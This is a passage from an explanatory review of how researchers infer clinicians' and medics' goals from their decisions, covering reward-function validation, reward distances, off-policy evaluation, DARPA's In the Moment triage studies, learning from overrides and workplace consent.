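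An imitation model's score also depends on how it is calculated. Sun and Tang's models scored about 0.95 when the researchers pooled all predictions, but only 0.77 to 0.81 when they averaged over the 25 dose combinations. The pooled score mostly reflects common choices, such as giving no drug, so it can be high even when the models predict rarer choices poorly.

An inferred goal cannot predict doctors' decisions better than imitation where records are plentiful. If doctors treat 40% of poor responders, the best possible prediction is 40%, which a copying model gets by counting. The reward function has an advantage where records are scarce. For patients with a gain of 0.8, the vasopressor weights predict that doctors treat 92%, while a model that copies the most similar group would predict 73%. Testing predictions on ordinary patients can rule out bad reward functions but cannot identify the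 right one.

### Predicting what happens when conditions change

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an algorithm that has learned the order A, C, B. The error does no harm while A is available, but once A is gone, the algorithm chooses C, the user's least favourite.

A drug shortage can expose errors in an inferred goal. A researcher could fit the goal's weights to records from before the 2011 noradrenaline shortage, remove noradrenaline from the options, and predict which patients would receive phenylephrine instead. She has to keep the weights fixed, since refitting them would only describe the new behaviour.

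An improved drug would allow a similar test. Suppose a new version of the vasopressor raises poor responders' gain from 0.2 to 0.35, and the doctors know it. The inferred weights predict that the treatment rate will rise from 40% to 57%, while a reward function that merely restates past behaviour predicts that it will stay at 40%. Both fit the old records equally well, but data from a few hundred new patients would distinguish them.

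New guidelines are harder to interpret because they can change what doctors believe, what they want, or how much trouble they face for departing from the guideline. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drug treatment after strokes in South Korea, using only admissions after a 2018 guideline had standardised practice. That keeps the behaviour consistent, but someone inferring doctors' goals could use the earlier admissions to predict treatment in the later ones. If the guideline reported new trial results, she should update the expected effects of treatment and keep the same weights on the doctors' goals. If the prediction still failed, she would have to ask doctors what had changed.

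Some predictions are safe even when the reward function remains ambiguous. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that, for certain changes in conditions, every reward function that fits the old behaviour implies the same new behaviour.

### Refitting under other assumptions

Researchers should also find out how much the inferred goal depends on their own choices. Suppose doctors treat 73% of patients who have one chance of a dose and would gain 0.5 from it. They immediately treat 15% of patients who would gain 0.2 now but 0.5 if they waited an hour. The same two percentages imply different goals under different assumptions:

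| Assumption about the doctors | Gain at which a dose is worth giving |
|---|---|
| Soft Bellman equations, no discounting | 0.29 |
| Soft Bellman equations, the next hour counts for 90% | 0.31 |
| Boltzmann rationality without the bonus for randomness, no discounting | 0.33 |
| They consider only the present hour | 0.39 |

For patients with only one chance of treatment, a dose is worth giving under every version when the gain is 0.5, but not when it is 0.2. A decision aid could rely on the inferred goal in these cases. At a gain of 0.35, the answer depends on whether doctors look ahead, so the aid should show both options.

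The way a study groups patients also needs checking. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis patients' readings into 100 groups and trained a recommender to improve survival. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new recommenders matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the figure fell to 14%. IRL studies that sort patients into groups could be just as sensitive to the starting point.

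Stable results are reassuring only about the assumptions the researcher varied. The table's four rows all assume that doctors know how well the drug works, so every row could be wrong by the same factor.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Refitting produces several reward functions, and their raw numbers can differ even when they represent the same goal. Multiplying every reward by three triples the total for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Potential shaping, which adds β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, doesn't change the best policy either. Each arrival in a state adds what the next departure subtracts, so over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T all that remains is

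β^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term approaches zero as the trajectory gets longer. The second depends only on the patient's starting state, which no treatment policy can change.

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It first standardises each reward function:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + β·m(s′) − m(s) − β·M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over all actions and next states, and M is the average of m over all states. This removes the shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions, which ignores their scale, and converts it to a distance:

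distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

For example, one reward function gives 1 whenever the patient's pressure is on target an hour later. A second function adds shaping, where Φ is 10 when the pressure is on target and 0 when it is below, and β is 0.9.

| Change over one hour | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
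| Low to low | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Low to on target | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| On target to low | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| On target to on target | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without standardising, the distance between the two functions is 0.38, although they lead to the same treatment. With standardising, it is 0.

The averages require a reward for every possible move between states, and real data contain only a fraction of these moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 squares. It has at least 10,000 possible moves between squares, but someone who can step only to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. Patients are similarly limited, since nobody goes from septic shock to good health in an hour. If the records in the earlier example never showed a patient going from on target to low, and the averages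 counted the reward for that move as zero, the distance between the two equivalent functions would rise from 0 to 0.46. Comparing the remaining raw rewards would give 0.50, so standardising would hardly help.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance called SRRD for this situation. It takes most of its averages over moves that follow naturally from each state in the data, and adds terms that cancel much of the leftover shaping. They prove that SRRD's worst-case leftover shaping, relative to the size of the rewards, is a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all the natural next moves.

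In simulated grids, SRRD recognised equivalent reward functions from fewer observations. The researchers also used the distances to identify whose behaviour a reward function came from. With MIMIC records and adversarial IRL, SRRD identified the source correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% for EPIC and 56.5% for a comparison without standardising. With another IRL method, EPIC was slightly ahead of SRRD, so SRRD's advantage in hospital data is modest.

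When the true goal is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions from different methods by their distance from one another, on the grounds that a large group is more likely to be correct. A large group is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption, because they may then make the same mistake.

### Asking experts to find the real one

Clinicians can notice faults that do not show up in any statistic, and Gottesman and colleagues recommend consulting experts at every stage. But a clinician who sees only one plausible reward function and knows it came from her colleagues' records may talk herself into agreeing with it.

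Decoys make the test harder to pass. The researcher could show each clinician five reward functions, the inferred one and four decoys, and ask which best describes how colleagues treat patients. The decoys could include a function with equal weights, one with two weights swapped, and one fitted after shuffling treatments among similar patients. In the ventilator study, equal weights matched doctors' combined decisions almost as often as the inferred weights did, so they would have made a good decoy. Neither the clinicians nor the person running the session should know which function was inferred.

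If 12 clinicians guessed independently, between two and three would be right on average, and six or more would be right only about 2% of the time. Few people can judge a weight of 4.67, so the test should show each function as a set of treatment choices for specific patients. A test with analysts should include the option that the person has no particular preference, because models of people's clicks have indicated preferences where there may have been none.

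Clinicians may still pick the function that matches the guideline or the priorities they would like to have, rather than the one that matches what they do. Asking them separately which function describes their colleagues and which one a decision aid should follow would help to distinguish actual priorities from ideal ones.

### Why a high estimated value is not confirmation

Many studies report how well a recommended policy would work instead of checking the goal behind it. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 papers, one of which estimated that keeping blood glucose within the recommended ranges would reduce 90-day sepsis mortality from 31% to 24.7%. The researchers calculated this from past records without treating anyone according to the policy, a method called off-policy evaluation.

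A common method, *importance sampling*, gives most weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is

w = Π π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

where Π multiplies over all the decisions in the record. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, one disagreement makes the weight zero.

Suppose a patient needs ten decisions, and at each one the doctor independently has a 70% chance of doing what the policy recommends. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Out of 1,000 patients, only about 28 would count towards the estimate, each with a weight of about 35. If a fifth of those 28 died, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate would run from roughly 5% to 35%, which is too wide to detect an improvement of six percentage points. With 20 decisions, fewer than one patient in 1,000 would count.

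The weights also depend on an estimate of how doctors behave. Raising the estimated chance of agreement at each decision from 70% to 75% halves a matching patient's weight after ten decisions.

Real studies have the same problem. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate of the learned policy's value. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

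When many patients have small weights, researchers report the *effective sample size*, which is (Σw)² / Σw². *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 for one policy. A single patient had two-thirds of the total weight.

The patients who count towards the estimate are also unusual. Gottesman and colleagues found that, with one estimator, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to work better than any other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so most deaths drop out of the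 calculation. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers of a well-known sepsis recommender defended their use of importance sampling but acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

Other methods estimate long-term value with a fitted model, which uses more of the records but can be badly wrong. In the stroke data, Rhee found that the value estimates produced while training the policies were 5 to 131 times higher than those from a separately fitted model. The separate model had problems too. It initially put one policy 0.0101 ahead of the doctors (p = 0.0002), on a scale where one point of disability is worth 0.167. But the reward partly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and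 was no longer statistically significant.

A policy's value measures how well the policy serves the reward function used to score it, so even a perfectly accurate value would not confirm an inferred goal. If the policy is scored on the inferred reward function, the test is circular, because the best policy for any goal scores well on that goal. If it is scored on survival, a high value suggests that the policy is good for patients, but not that it reflects what their doctors wanted.

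A policy based on the wrong goal can even score higher than one based on the right goal. Suppose the vasopressor doctors know how well the drug works and think a dose is worth giving only if it raises the chance of reaching the blood pressure target by at least 0.29, but a researcher wrongly infers a threshold of 0.14. A policy using her threshold treats both groups of patients, while one using the doctors' real threshold treats only the good responders. If the groups are the same size, the mistaken policy raises the average chance of reaching the target by 0.35 and the correct one by 0.25. An evaluation based on blood pressure would favour the mistaken policy because the evaluation leaves out the doctors' wish to spare patients the drug.

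One partial safeguard is to score policies with several reward functions. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for ventilator settings in patients with COVID-19. Of 17,182 policies that scored well at first, 44% failed when the researchers changed the balance between short-term gas exchange and long-term outcomes such as survival. One model whose policies passed both rounds of scoring was still biased against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers found by inspecting how it valued each action.

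### Tracing a symptom to its cause

When an inferred goal fails a check, the way it fails often suggests where to look.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm does not recover a known goal from simulated records | Too few patients, features that rise and fall together, or a programming error | Simulate more patients, then remove overlapping features |
| A weight has an implausible sign, such as a reward for high lactate | A straight-line reward, correlated readings or missing information | Fit curves and ask clinicians what the record omits |
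| Weights change between refits but predictions do not | Rescaling, shaping or correlated features | Compare ratios and reward distances |
| Weights and predictions both change between refits | Too few records, or sensitivity to time steps or patient groups | Use the goal only where the refits agree |
| Predictions are good for ordinary patients but poor after conditions change | The reward restates past behaviour, or doctors' beliefs or goals have changed | Base the reward on outcomes and ask doctors what they expect |
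| Predictions are no better than assuming that nothing changes | Time steps are too short, or the record contains few real decisions | Score only the moments when a doctor reconsidered treatment |
| Experts cannot tell the inferred goal from decoys | Several goals fit the records, or the descriptions are too abstract | Show patients for whom the candidate goals imply different treatments |
| A policy has a high estimated value but a tiny effective sample size | A few unusual patients dominate the estimate | Evaluate a policy closer to current practice |

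## Using inferred goals in advice, and whether it helps

Even a correctly inferred goal can lead to poor advice if a decision aid uses it badly. An aid might act on a goal without telling the doctor, or ask her about it so often that she stops answering. Most of the direct evidence comes from a US military research programme, which has measured whether people trust software that matches their priorities, but not whether patients do better as a result.

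### Asking, assuming and staying silent

An aid should ask the doctor about her goals only if the answer could change its advice. In the vasopressor example, a new consultant gave a weight of 4.67 to reaching the blood pressure target and either 1.34 or 2.33 to avoiding a dose. After she had treated two poor responders, the lower weight had a probability of 80%. If a dose would raise the next patient's chance of reaching the target by 0.35, its value to her is 0.29 under the lower weight (0.35 × 4.67 − 1.34) and −0.70 under the higher one.

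If the aid has to guess, it should recommend the dose, which has an expected value of about 0.1. But that guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, which would lose 0.70, so asking first gains 0.14 on average. She values that gain the same as a three-percentage-point increase in the patient's chance of reaching the target, which probably justifies a question that takes a few seconds.

Showing the doctor the inferred goal lets her correct it, but she may accept a wrong guess, as users did in Microsoft's Excel experiment. Conditional advice reduces this risk. "If you are protecting the kidneys, check urine output before raising the dose again" is still useful to a consultant who is trying to protect the brain, because she can see that it does not apply.

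Giving reasons may also affect trust, but the evidence is weak. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, had 263 civilians with no medical training choose which casualties to treat first. The participants then rated an artificial decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Those who saw no explanation tended to trust it less than those who could open one with a button, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.64, p = 0.10). In the study's estimates, leaving out the explanation reduced trust more when the software disagreed with the participant. This contradicts Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the software, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

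Designers also have to choose between matching the individual doctor and matching her profession. A common compromise is to start from the profession's average and move towards the individual as her records accumulate. If the average counts as much as 60 decisions, a consultant's 20 relevant decisions get a weight of 20/80, or 25%. If her records suggest that a dose is worth giving for a gain of 0.20, and her colleagues' threshold is 0.29, the aid would use about 0.27. It should move towards her records only if the difference reflects her priorities, and the radiologist study showed how easily a difference in skill can be mistaken for a difference in priorities.

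It is often best to give no advice. According to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement*, clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. At the lower rate, staff see about two alerts for each one they accept, and at the higher rate they see 25. An aid that has correctly inferred a doctor's goals could withhold advice when her decision already serves them. Similarly, Socratic interrupted a team only when the expected benefit was large enough.

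### In the Moment: measuring a medic's priorities

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called In the Moment, which tests whether people are more willing to delegate difficult decisions to software that shares their priorities. DARPA (2023) describes difficult decisions as those that have no correct answer and on which trusted experts disagree. The programme's main example is battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) uses "trust" to mean willingness to delegate such decisions. Delegating goes further than using a decision aid, because the medic hands over the decision instead of taking advice about it.

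The programme describes people by their *key decision-making attributes*. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines these as things other than competence that shape an expert's difficult decisions, such as values or ways of handling uncertainty. There is no standard list, and DARPA is still looking for attributes that predict trust in different fields. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

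- *Merit focus* is how far a medic prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far she prioritises patients with closer ties to her own unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far she puts her own safety first when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has found.

Researchers measure these attributes by asking people to choose between options that differ on them. For example, a medic might have to choose whether to treat an injured attacker or his injured victim first. If she chooses the victim in eight of ten such cases, a simple merit score would be 0.8. This is a stated preference, since she makes the choices on paper. The score also doesn't show how much worse the attacker's injuries would have to be before she treated him first. To measure that, researchers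 would have to vary the injuries too, as in a discrete choice experiment.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built an early set of 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (closely related to merit focus). Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each option as high or low on an attribute. Utilitarianism had 21 scenarios, while following protocol had only three.

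### Steering a language model to match

Hu and colleagues steered language models by describing an attribute in the prompt and asking for a decision that was high or low on it. To make the result more reliable, they asked five times for a high decision and five times for a low one. When the target was high, they counted each answer to the high prompt as a vote for the option chosen in that answer, and each answer to the low prompt as a vote against the option chosen there.

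Suppose three of the five high prompts produce option A and two produce option B, while all five low prompts produce A. Option A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the software chooses B. The model favours A whatever the prompt, and the subtraction removes that bias. With the best model, Llama 2 13B, the share of choices that matched a low target rose from 51% without steering to 76% with the prompt alone and 86% with the voting. However, the researchers designed the labels to be obvious to people, so real triage decisions would probably be harder to match.

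Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separated judging the options from choosing between them. The language model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the person's profile:

distance = √( Σ (option's score − person's score)² )

Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on merit focus and 0.2 on affiliation focus. A driver from her unit has caused a crash and injured a stranger. The model scores the option of treating the stranger first at 0.9 for merit and 0.4 for affiliation, and the option of treating the driver first at 0.2 and 0.9. The medic's scores are 0.22 away from the first option and 0.92 away from the second, so the software chooses the closer one, treating the stranger first. For a medic who scores 0.3 and 0.8, the distances are 0.72 and 0.14, so it chooses treating the driver first. The model does not have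 to score the options again for the second medic, and either medic can inspect the scores and dispute them.

Adams and colleagues tested this on moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. The method chose the option closest to the target 55% to 56% of the time with small models and one attempt per score. Averaging five attempts with a 70-billion-parameter model raised this to 59% on the moral questions and 68% on the chatbot answers. These results are better than random choice, but an aid that was wrong about a third of the time would often misrepresent its user. Newer models would probably score the options more accurately.

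The distance rule gives every attribute equal weight, even one that hardly matters in the case, and a better model would not fix this. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, the company that built this software for DARPA, describes a later version that also predicts which attributes are relevant.

### Whether medics trusted software that shared their priorities

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military staff, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, and analysed results from 64. They first measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant triage decisions from an aligned system (steered towards a profile close to their own), a misaligned system (steered towards a distant profile) and an unsteered baseline.

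| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether alignment on one attribute predicted trust | r = 0.22 (p = 0.002) |
| Whether alignment on several attributes predicted trust | r = 0.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Whether alignment predicted choosing the aligned system over the baseline | Odds ratio 2.75 (p < 0.001) |
| How often delegators chose the aligned system when they had to pick one | 85% |

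A correlation of 0.23 is small, as alignment explains only about 5% of the variation in trust. The odds ratio means each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise an even chance to 73%. The 85% figure matches the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60% in the first.

Participants had to choose between two systems, so a medic who would rather decide for herself could still prefer the aligned system to the baseline. The 85% figure therefore does not mean that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions, although Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target that way. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recommends logging what people hand over, inspect and take back, instead of relying on what they say they would delegate. It points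 out that someone who delegates a lot but steps in promptly may be supervising better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing.

The participants may also have trusted the aligned system simply because it made the choices they would have made. Smith and colleagues defined alignment as making the same choice, and found similar correlations with trust (0.15 and 0.22) in their two groups of civilians. To find out whether shared goals matter in themselves, researchers would need to study the cases where advice is most useful, when the software has the medic's goals but makes a different choice, perhaps because it detected internal bleeding that she missed.

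### Virtual reality, the UK trials and cybersecurity

Choices on paper may not predict what a medic does in an emergency, so McVay and colleagues compared participants' attribute scores with their behaviour in a virtual-reality emergency that they could move around freely. They report that the scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients for priority and how they reacted to threats. This is encouraging because it links stated preferences to behaviour in a more realistic setting, but McVay and colleagues do not report how strong the links were.

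The UK ran its own trials in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says the trials measured merit focus, affiliation focus, and the weight medics gave to the length and quality of a patient's life. Medics worked through scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. They reviewed decisions by an apparent lead medic, who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

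This kept attitudes to AI from affecting the comparison, but the trials therefore measured willingness to delegate to an apparent colleague. Medics might be less willing if they knew they were delegating to software. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results.

In the Moment's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. Someone defending a network has to balance confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). Rebuilding an infected server protects the data on it but interrupts the service. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tried to adjust automated defence software to such priorities during an attack, without retraining it. They mixed two policies:

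π(a | o) = (1 − α) · π_performance(a | o) + α · π_priority(a | o)

Here o is what the software can observe, and α sets how much the chosen priority counts. If the performance policy restores the database server with probability 0.1 and the confidentiality policy does so with probability 0.7, an α of 0.5 gives a combined probability of 0.4.

In a simulated network of 16 computers, actions matched the chosen priority almost 100% of the time when α was 1 and about 51% when it was 0.5, but the standard defence score fell as α rose. The score fell partly because Mujtaba and colleagues had excluded from it the servers that mattered for these priorities. They also tried an adaptive version that switched to the priority policy only after an attacker had damaged one of those servers. It matched the priority about 52% of the time, hardly more than the fixed mixture's 51%, because it always reacted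 at least one step late.

Software that learned the priority during training matched it about 91% of the time on the small network but almost never on the largest, which had 61 computers. Adjusting the policy after training worked at every network size. A security team could therefore change its priorities during an attack, but it would have to state them. The researchers set the priorities themselves rather than inferring them from anyone's behaviour.

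### Priorities that may not deserve copying

Medics' trust in software that shares their priorities does not show that those priorities are good for patients. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car hits a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious, but a model steered towards high moral desert treats the other person first because of their "moral merit". A medic who also gives moral merit a lot of weight might well trust the steered model more, even if the thief died waiting for treatment.

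Affiliation focus raises the same problem, since a medic who favours her own unit makes others wait. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. An aid that copied either attribute could help medics break that rule more consistently. It could also make their decisions seem more legitimate by attaching a score and a written reason.

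*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that anyone who builds a steerable model has to decide which attributes are acceptable for steering it. For triage, one solution is to rank patients by medical urgency first and use the medic's priorities only to choose between patients with equally urgent needs. The advice could still take into account the medic's search-or-stay preference, because medics can reasonably disagree about whether to look for more casualties. Researchers could still measure merit and affiliation focus to warn medics about their own biases.

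*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that people can make hard choices easier by following rules and routines or proceeding in small steps, as well as by delegating. A fixed rule based on medical urgency might protect patients better than a delegate with the medic's values, and it would let her colleagues predict her decisions.

### Learning from overrides

Once an aid is in use, clinicians' overrides become a new source of evidence about their goals. What the software should learn from an override depends on why the clinician disagreed, so *Learning from Disagreement*, published in April 2026, distinguishes five types:

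| Type of override | Example | What the software should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the doctor that he is not taking his tablets | Its picture of the patient is incomplete |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because the patient's potassium is high | Its reward function may be wrong |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
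| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The local rule |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient to be safe | The clinician may need support |

Clinicians seldom say which type applies, so the software has to estimate it from their past overrides, what they did instead and how their colleagues responded. An override is especially informative when the clinician changes the recommendation. A doctor who halves the suggested dose probably agrees with the choice of drug, and the size of her change indicates how far off the dose was.

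A decision aid can get worse if it mistakes clinicians' limited capability for disagreement with its advice. Suppose it advises 50 clinicians to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Fifteen accept the advice, and 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they aren't confident about starting the drug. If the software counts every response equally, it will rank referral above the drug and stop recommending the drug. *Learning from Disagreement* calls this *suppression bias*. It affects correct but difficult advice, where clinicians may need the most help.

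The proposed remedy is a choice model that depends on the clinician's capability κ, a number between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that she overrides the advice is

P(override) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (R_advice − R_alternative)))

with β = β₀ + β₁·κ

R is the reward of each option, and β measures how reliably the clinician's choices follow it. If β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2 and the advised option's reward is one unit higher than the alternative's, a clinician with a capability of 0.9 overrides the advice 9% of the time, and one with a capability of 0.2 overrides it 29% of the time.

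The software also multiplies each response by β when it fits the reward function. Because β then counts twice, a clinician's initial influence on the estimate is proportional to β². Suppose the 35 who refer have a capability of 0.2 and a β of 0.9, while the 15 who accept have a capability of 0.9 and a β of 2.3. The total influence is then 35 × 0.9² = 28 for referral and 15 × 2.3² = 79 for the drug, so the software keeps recommending the drug. But if β₀ is 2 and β₁ is 1, the totals are 169 and 126, and the software still suppresses the drug. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on β₀ and β₁, which the paper does not estimate.

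The formula also cannot explain the behaviour that motivated it. Low capability moves the probability of overriding correct advice towards 50%, but never above it. Yet in the paper's illustration, nurse practitioners early in their careers override the advice 80% of the time, so they are not choosing at random. Someone who has never started the drug may reasonably believe that her patient is safer with a cardiologist, just as less skilled radiologists may be right to diagnose pneumonia more often. A better model would let the value of each option depend on who carries it out. The aid could then try to raise the value of starting the drug, for example by showing her the patient's kidney results and a dosing schedule, as the paper suggests.

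Estimating capability is harder still. The software alternates between estimating the reward function from clinicians' weighted responses and rating each clinician by how well that function predicts her behaviour. An excellent doctor who disagrees with her colleagues can therefore get a low rating and lose influence over the next estimate. The paper acknowledges this circularity and proposes rejecting any reward function that favours treatments associated with worse patient outcomes. That would require separating the effect of treatment from how ill the patients were, which is difficult with ordinary records.

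The framework has not yet been validated. Its developers, who work for the company Altitude, based it on experience with one platform and plan to report tests of its predictions separately.

### When advice shapes the behaviour it learns from

An aid that learns from doctors it has already advised may end up learning from its own advice. In the vasopressor example, doctors treated 73% of good responders and 40% of poor responders. If an aid recommends treating only good responders, and doctors follow it without thinking in 30% of cases, they will now treat 81% of good responders (0.7 × 73% + 30%) and 28% of poor responders (0.7 × 40%).

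If a researcher refits the model to the new records, the weight on reaching the target rises from 4.67 to about 8.0 and the weight on avoiding a dose rises from 1.34 to about 2.5. The doctors' goals haven't changed, but the aid's estimate of them now appears more certain, and it will generate fewer questions. The gain at which the aid recommends a dose also rises, from 0.29 to 0.32. For a patient with a gain of 0.30, the aid would switch from recommending the dose to advising against it.

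Analysts' tools can create the same kind of loop. If an aid infers that an analyst is interested in a cleric and shows her more documents about him, she will probably open some of them. A model that measures commitment by how often a goal appears in the log will then rate her as more committed to studying him.

Loops of this kind are hard to notice from inside the system. *Learning from Disagreement* describes an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The software learns to recommend referral less often, and once it stops recommending it, clinicians have no recommendation to accept or override. Override rates fall, which looks like success, while the few patients who need a cardiologist get worse.

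The paper suggests occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations, comparing the software with guidelines and monitoring which advice has disappeared. A hospital could also ask doctors to enter their own decision before they see the advice, or withhold advice in a random sample of low-risk cases, and refit the model only to decisions made before or without the advice. The first method takes up doctors' time, and the second leaves some doctors without help.

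### Consent to a profile at work

A model of a doctor's goals is also a record about an employee. The system in *Learning from Disagreement* would include a dashboard showing supervisors which clinicians have capability gaps and whether those gaps are closing. This could help a hospital arrange training. But the estimates rely on uncertain inferences about why clinicians overrode the system's advice, and a supervisor might treat a low score as proof of incompetence.

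One part of the proposed profile scores whether a clinician's usual practice aims for the best patient outcomes or follows what makes sense under fee-for-service payment. For clinicians who score low, the software would link its advice to the outcome targets in the organisation's payment contract. However, a doctor could score low because she thinks those targets are wrong for her patients.

The attributes in the military studies are just as sensitive. A medic may be willing to tell a researcher, but not her commanding officer, that she would put her own safety first. Volunteers in a study can refuse to be profiled more easily than employees, who may worry that refusing will look suspicious. If staff expect the profile to affect their careers, they may start accepting advice they disagree with, and their choices will reveal less about their goals.

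Consent would mean more if staff knew which records the software used and who could see the result, and if they could inspect and correct their own profiles. Hospitals could also keep the profiles used for advice separate from performance reviews, and let people use an aid based on their profession's average priorities instead of their own. For a consultant with only 20 relevant decisions, using the average would change the advice very little.

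### What outcome trials have measured

There is little evidence that using inferred goals in advice improves outcomes. Socratic's randomised trial measured scores in computer games, ProactiveVA's evaluation had no random assignment, and In the Moment has measured only trust, delegation and behaviour in simulated emergencies. None of these studies measured whether patients recovered better or working analysts reached more accurate conclusions.

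A hospital trial would need at least three groups of patients. Doctors would treat one group without an aid, another with an aid based on the profession's average goals, and a third with an aid based on each doctor's own inferred goals. Comparing only the first and third groups could show that advice helps, but not that inferring individual goals adds to the benefit.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 30% of patients die under current care, a trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%. The difference between the two kinds of aid would probably be smaller, so detecting it would take even more patients. Researchers could start with outcomes closer to the decision, such as whether doctors stand by their choices a week later and whether patients received the treatment that fitted their own priorities.
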